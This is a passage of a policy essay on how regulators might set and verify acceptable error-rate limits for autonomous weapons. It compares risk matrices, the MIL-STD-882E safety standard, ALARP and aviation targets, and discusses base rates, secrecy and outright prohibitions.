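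The description did not say what the 85% was a percentage of. If 85% of the munition's attacks hit real targets, 15% are wrong. But if the software correctly classifies 85% of military vehicles and 85% of everything else, then among the 1,000 objects above it would flag 17 military vehicles and 147 other objects, and 90% of the attacks would be wrong. Some of the experts may have disagreed because they had different weapons in mind. (By another common measure, the share of all objects classified correctly, software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate here.)

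### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues proposed a method for assessing a weapon's risk and deciding how much to tolerate. They adapted it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because climate risks also depend on many interacting factors and on the local context.

The method starts with four "determinants" of risk:

- Hazard is the source of possible harm. For an autonomous weapon, it includes how much the weapon does by itself, whether it learns, how well it recognises targets, how large its warhead is, and how far and how long it can fly.
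- Exposure covers whoever and whatever the weapon could reach, such as civilians, friendly troops, power stations and groundwater. Blanchard and colleagues also include legal and ethical principles, such as distinction, that the weapon's use could undermine.
- Vulnerability is how easily the exposed people and things could suffer harm. Civilians are more vulnerable if they cannot afford to leave, for example, and soldiers are more vulnerable if nobody has trained them to work near the weapon.
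- Response means the measures that reduce the risk, from time limits and remote deactivation to audits and liability rules.

Each determinant has components, which the method calls drivers. Drivers can add up independently, act in combination, or set off others in a chain. Assessors also consider outside risks, such as political pressure to deploy a weapon before testing is finished. Regulation creates risks too, since a strict rule might block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

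The assessors then place the weapon in a matrix. Likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response, while severity depends on all four determinants.

| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
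| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Likelihood runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so the first column includes anything up to a one-in-five chance. A 15% chance of serious harm therefore counts as negligible and a 15% chance of major harm as low, which is far too lenient for a weapon. The matrix also does not define the severity levels or specify whether the likelihood applies to one attack, one mission or a whole war. Blanchard and colleagues present it only as a starting point and acknowledge that analysts have criticised risk matrices in general. A regulator that adopted it would need much narrower columns at the low end.

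Most usefully, the method takes account of how much the assessors know. They rate their background knowledge as strong, medium or weak, depending on how much relevant data they have, how sound their assumptions are, how well they understand the weapon and whether experts agree. If their knowledge is weak, they can treat a probability in the first column like a well-supported one in the second. This would give developers a reason to test their weapons thoroughly, because ignorance would count against them.

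The last ingredient is risk appetite, or how much risk a community is willing to take to achieve its aims. Blanchard and colleagues suggest estimating this with a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

(interference with a principle × weight of that principle) / (importance of the military benefit × weight of that interest)

A higher result favours protecting the principle. Suppose a forum gives distinction and national defence equal weight, scores a drone's interference with distinction as 4, and scores the benefit of destroying some tanks as 2. The result is 4 divided by 2, or 2, which favours restricting the drone. If a general persuades the forum to score the benefit as 16, the result falls to 0.25, which favours using it. The formula shows where people disagree but does not resolve the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers because people could see them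 as arbitrary.

The law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so a forum could weigh only the chance of hitting them by mistake. Haque objects to weighing even that chance.

### The Alpha-100 near two villages

An exercise from SIPRI can illustrate how the method would work. In it, an imaginary munition called the Alpha-100 hunts tanks in an empty combat zone, and an upgraded version hunts them between two villages. Suppose a commander considers using the original version in both places.

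| | Empty combat zone | Farmland between two villages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | It can search 20 square kilometres for two hours without a radio link, with 85% accuracy on open ground | The same, but accuracy falls to 65% in cluttered surroundings |
| Exposure | Enemy crews and possibly friendly troops; nobody has seen civilians there since the war began | Villagers, tractors, buses and houses as well |
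| Vulnerability | Any civilian who did enter would be far from help | Farmers may be unable to leave and unaware of the munition |
| Response | Limits on time and area; an operator can intervene if the link works | The same, though the commander could also warn the villagers |

The long search and the software's lack of training on civilian objects add to the risk. Clutter near the villages also makes the munition less accurate where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator could be unable to stop a strike on a tractor. Neighbours might then run to help the driver, and a second munition could detect a group of vehicles at the same spot.

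Suppose planners put the chance of seriously harming civilians at 10% per mission in the empty zone and 30% near the villages. The matrix rates the first mission as negligible and the second as high. But testers have tried the Alpha-100 only in simulations and mock missions, so reviewers might call the evidence weak and move the first mission one column to the right. Its rating would then jump straight from negligible to high. The caution is sensible, but the categories are so broad that the reviewers' opinion of the tests affects the rating more than the planners' estimate does.

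The forum would then have to decide how much risk to accept, and the Stockholm exercise gives some idea of how it might decide. Bruun reports that most participants tolerated a munition with no radio link that hunted tanks in an area free of civilians. When civilians might be present, everyone wanted much tighter controls, but they disagreed about whether to rule out such weapons. Some would have accepted a greater risk to civilians if the target was valuable enough.

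The four determinants make a good checklist because they cover the villagers and the radio link as well as the software, but they do not give a regulator a limit to enforce.

### What safety engineers write down

Safety engineers have had to set such limits for decades. The US Department of Defense's general standard is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). It also combines severity with probability, but its optional numerical scale is much stricter at the low end. A hazard that could kill someone is in the top severity category, "catastrophic".

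| Probability level | Example range | Risk level if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |

On this scale, a 10% chance of killing a civilian by mistake is a high risk, and a potentially fatal hazard can be a low risk only if engineers eliminate it. The standard also explains that a frequency needs a denominator, such as missile firings, flight hours or the life of one item.

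According to a presentation from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, a committee chose these figures. "One in a million" came from the munitions world and seemed unattainable. The scale jumps from one in 1,000 to one in a million because the committee had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time. The numbers are still useful as shared conventions, but nobody derived them from what the public would accept.

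The standard can allow even a high risk, because it defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. An official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree if the risk is serious or high. It is valuable to make a named person responsible in this way. But the users' representative comes from the military, and no one represents civilians who live where the weapon will be used.

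The standard has other gaps as a guide to autonomous weapons. It covers "mishaps", meaning unintentional harm, so its original text dealt mainly with accidents. In September 2023 the Pentagon added a definition of civilian harm and told programmes to identify relevant requirements. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says the aim was to encourage features such as a planned way to abort an attack after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group had since found 62 gaps in the standard and that a full revision was possible. The severity scale also puts a mistake that kills one person in the same category as one that kills fifty.

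The Department of Defense warns that engineers cannot estimate software failure rates from historical data as they do for hardware. The standard therefore bases its requirements on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. If software controls a potentially lethal system and nothing else can intervene in time, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they do not, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. This is a sensible way to decide how much checking to do, but it does not show how often the weapon will attack the wrong target.

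Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP* explains that this involves weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major industrial hazards, divides risks into those that are unacceptable, those that are broadly acceptable, and those in between, which are tolerable only if they are ALARP. Companies must therefore keep reducing a risk even after it falls below the upper limit, for as long as it is reasonable to do so.

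The Ministry of Defence's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013) applies the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) to military equipment. The principle would suit autonomous weapons fairly well, because it resembles the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. But in a war, the "trouble" of controlling a risk can include losing soldiers or failing to stop an attack, so a force could use ALARP to justify a great deal of danger to civilians. The upper limit on risk would have to prevent this. Risk targets can also mislead people, as the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in their critique of industrial practice, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

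Aviation sets the strictest targets. US and European guidance for large airliners treats a catastrophic system failure as acceptable only if it is extremely improbable, at around one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of components, and they add independent backups.

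That method does not transfer easily to a weapon whose main danger is mistaking a bus for a tank. Nobody knows how often its software will fail with unfamiliar vehicles, a backup camera may make the same mistake, and an enemy will try to cause failures. The committee revising two aviation safety standards deliberately left cybersecurity out of them, according to Aerospace America. Regulators of autonomous weapons could borrow aviation's practice of setting stricter limits for worse outcomes, but nobody could verify that a weapon met a target of one in a billion.

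### Seven parts of a usable limit

The HSE states a risk clearly in *ALARP "at a glance"* when it says that a worker in Great Britain has less than a one in 100,000 chance each year of a fatal accident at work. The statement specifies the harm, who faces it, over what period and how likely it is. A limit for an autonomous weapon needs more detail because the conditions vary so much. The table gives an illustrative limit for a drone that hunts armoured vehicles.

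| What to state | Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What counts as a failure? | An attack on anything other than an enemy armoured vehicle |
| Unit | Out of how many of what? | No more than 1 in 100 engagements |
| Conditions | Where and when does the limit apply? | Open farmland in daylight, where at least one scanned object in 50 is a target |
| Statistical confidence | How sure must testers be? | 95%, from independent trials |
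| Comparator | What is the alternative? | The drone must cause no more expected civilian harm than any other feasible way of destroying the vehicles |
| Who bears the risk | Whom could it hurt? | Separate figures for civilians and friendly troops |
| Consequence | What happens if the weapon exceeds the limit? | The force suspends it and investigates |

To meet the confidence requirement, testers would need about 300 engagements without a mistake, or more if the drone made any.

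Harm needs to be defined carefully, because under this definition a strike on an empty tractor is a failure, but a strike on a real tank that also kills the passengers of a nearby bus is not. The regulator would need a separate limit on civilian casualties, and commanders would still have to judge whether each attack was proportionate.

The conditions must include how common real targets are. With 95% detection and 1% false alarms, about 4% of attacks would be wrong if 200 of the 1,000 objects were military vehicles, but 84% would be wrong if only two were. A force could therefore pass a test on a range full of tanks and then exceed the limit on an ordinary road with the same software.

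Stating who bears the risk can show a trade-off that is hidden in a single figure. If engineers make the drone fire at less certain matches, it will miss fewer tanks that might kill friendly soldiers, but it will hit more civilian vehicles. Total expected deaths might fall while civilians became less safe. Shanahan explains that US commanders assess "risk to mission" and "risk to force", where force means American, allied and partner personnel. Neither term includes foreign civilians, although reducing civilian casualties is also an aim of US weapons development.

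A risk limit is binding only if exceeding it has a consequence. Under the American safety standard, officials who learn after fielding a weapon that a risk is greater than they thought must formally accept the new risk, so the weapon can stay in use if they sign. A stricter regulator could set a trigger for suspension. Suppose the drone makes 4 wrong attacks in its first 100. If its true error rate were 1%, it would make 4 or more only about 2% of the time, so there would be good reason to suspend its use while investigators found out why.

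### Would a number license civilian deaths?

If a government announces that one attack in 100 may hit the wrong target, soldiers might treat those mistakes as permitted. Bruun warns that even less explicit discussions, such as scenario exercises like the one in Stockholm, could help to normalise weapons that some people think should not exist.

If a regulator doesn't state the error rate it accepts, people will still die, and critics will have no figure to dispute. The regulator can make stating a rate less dangerous by treating it as a ceiling and requiring the force to reduce errors further wherever feasible, as the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle does. It should also limit the total number of errors, because under a 1% limit a force could make 10,000 attacks and hit the wrong target 100 times without a breach. One way to do this would be to require a new review after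 a set number of wrong attacks.

A numerical limit on errors could still make mistaken strikes easier to accept. A commander troubled by one might feel better on learning that the error rate is within the limit. That seems a real drawback, and a good reason to investigate every wrong attack even when the weapon is within the limit.

### Harms that no probability excuses

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how often the weapons fail. Several participants in Stockholm thought that reducing a person to data points was dehumanising. If they are right, every killing of a soldier by an autonomous weapon is wrong, even if the weapon never hits a civilian.

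Other harms may be too serious to accept even if they are very unlikely. Blanchard and colleagues' matrix would rate a one in ten chance of major harm as low, and has no special category for a nuclear launch. Shanahan's alternative puts such cases first. It divides military AI into five levels:

1. Weapons with excessive risks, which states should not use and perhaps should not develop. Examples are AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons and, possibly, lethal weapons that keep learning in the field and that nobody can stop.
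2. High-risk weapons, which need the strictest safeguards.
3. Medium-risk weapons, which would normally include purely defensive ones.
4. Critical decision-support systems, such as software that plans attacks.
5. Non-critical systems, such as software for personnel records.

The Ploughshares Monitor's *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons* (2021) also combines risk categories with bans, but its bans would cover far more weapons. Its unacceptable category includes anti-personnel weapons and any weapon that operates without meaningful human control. Shanahan would permit many of these with safeguards.

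A regulator taking a risk-based approach can first prohibit the weapons it considers wrong or too dangerous, however unlikely the harm, then set limits for the rest. The hard part is agreeing on which weapons to prohibit. In Stockholm, almost everyone in the group opposed weapons that select civilians taking part in hostilities, whatever the context, but the group split evenly over one that would attack soldiers in trenches.

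### Secret data and an absent public

Armed forces will not want to publish where their weapons fail, because an enemy could exploit the faults. For many new weapons, data on failures may not exist.

Secrecy is a reason to restrict who sees the details, but a government can still publish the limit. Cleared inspectors could examine the test results and report only whether the weapon passed. When data are missing, a regulator can put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* require applicants for a launch licence to show in a safety case that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Similarly, if there is little evidence about how an autonomous weapon behaves, a regulator could restrict it to empty areas until testers know more.

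Secret inspections work only if the inspectors are independent and can refuse approval. A foreign government would have little reason to trust another country's secret inspections, so they suit national regulation much better than a treaty.

It is also unclear who should set the limit. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but they concede that defining a global community for this purpose would be difficult. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved throughout, because rules have to reflect how the models behave. States already discuss these weapons in Geneva and New York (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*), but neither forum gives a vote to the people most likely to live where the weapons are used.

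States can make some progress without a global community. Shanahan thinks they could agree on a common vocabulary and method for assessing risks even if each chose its own limits. A British document on nuclear safety, available from the ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, similarly says that industry needs to be clear about acceptable limits even though they vary between hazards. If several countries stated their limits in the same units, outsiders could at least compare them. The mine protocol shows that states can sometimes agree on numbers too.

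National limits still leave a problem of fairness, because civilians near a battlefield often cannot vote for the government that sends the drones, while a factory's neighbours can usually vote for the government that regulates it. A government should therefore not consider only how much risk its own public will accept.

### Better than which human?

Comparing autonomous weapons with people seems to let a regulator avoid choosing a number for the risk it accepts. In 2023 the United States argued at the UN talks that banning these weapons from populated areas could be counterproductive. In its example, as Bruun summarises it, a force defending itself against an attack in such an area might endanger fewer civilians by using an autonomous weapon that was more accurate and had a smaller warhead than other weapons.

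An autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than people do, and a regulator who ignored this possibility might force soldiers to use a worse weapon. But the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. In the coalition's air war in Iraq, for example, the share of strikes that killed civilians was below 0.7% by the official count and about 20% by the journalists' count. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in 5% of its strikes, its rate would be about a quarter of the journalists' figure but more than seven times the official one.

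The alternative to an autonomous attack may be a human firing the same weapon, but the force might also wait for a clearer view, use a remotely piloted drone or not attack at all. If autonomous weapons make attacks cheaper, a force may carry out more of them. Halving the error rate while making three times as many attacks would increase the number of mistakes by half.

Comparing an autonomous weapon with human operators works better as an additional test than as a replacement for a fixed limit. The regulator would have to specify the task, the human operators' equipment and time, and how investigators counted mistakes by the weapon and by the humans.

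### What an outsider could check

A regulator could state the risk it accepts as a published number, a rating in a risk matrix or an outright prohibition. Outsiders can check different things depending on which form it uses.

| | Published number | Qualitative matrix | Fixed prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | No more than 1 wrong attack in 100 | "High risk, extra safeguards required" | No autonomous weapons that target people |
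| What an outsider can check with the records | Whether tests and combat results meet the limit | Whether officials assessed each factor and gave reasons | Whether the weapon's target profiles include people |
| What an outsider can check without them | Whether the limit is strict enough, but not whether the force meets it | Very little, unless officials publish their reasons | Occasionally, whether a strike appears to break the ban |
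| Easiest way around it | Test in easy conditions | Call the likelihood or severity lower | Redefine the category, or change the software later |

A published numerical limit on risk gives critics the most to challenge, but they need the force's records to check whether the force complies. A duty to log every engagement is therefore almost as important as the limit.

A matrix is better suited to the early design stage, when engineers know roughly what could go wrong but have no test results. They can use it to identify design changes, such as shortening the search time or adding a way to abort an attack. It is weak as a public promise because two honest assessors can rate the same drone differently, and an outsider cannot show that either is wrong.

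A prohibition can be the easiest rule to check if it concerns something visible, like the number of submunitions in a cluster bomb. Bans on autonomous functions are harder to verify. A software update might switch a drone from targeting tanks to targeting people, and inspectors may not be able to tell from a wreck whether a person or a program chose the target. They would need access to the software and its update history. But they would not need to estimate a failure rate, so a ban on targeting people could take effect long before anyone had enough data to set a credible acceptable failure rate for weapons that target tanks.
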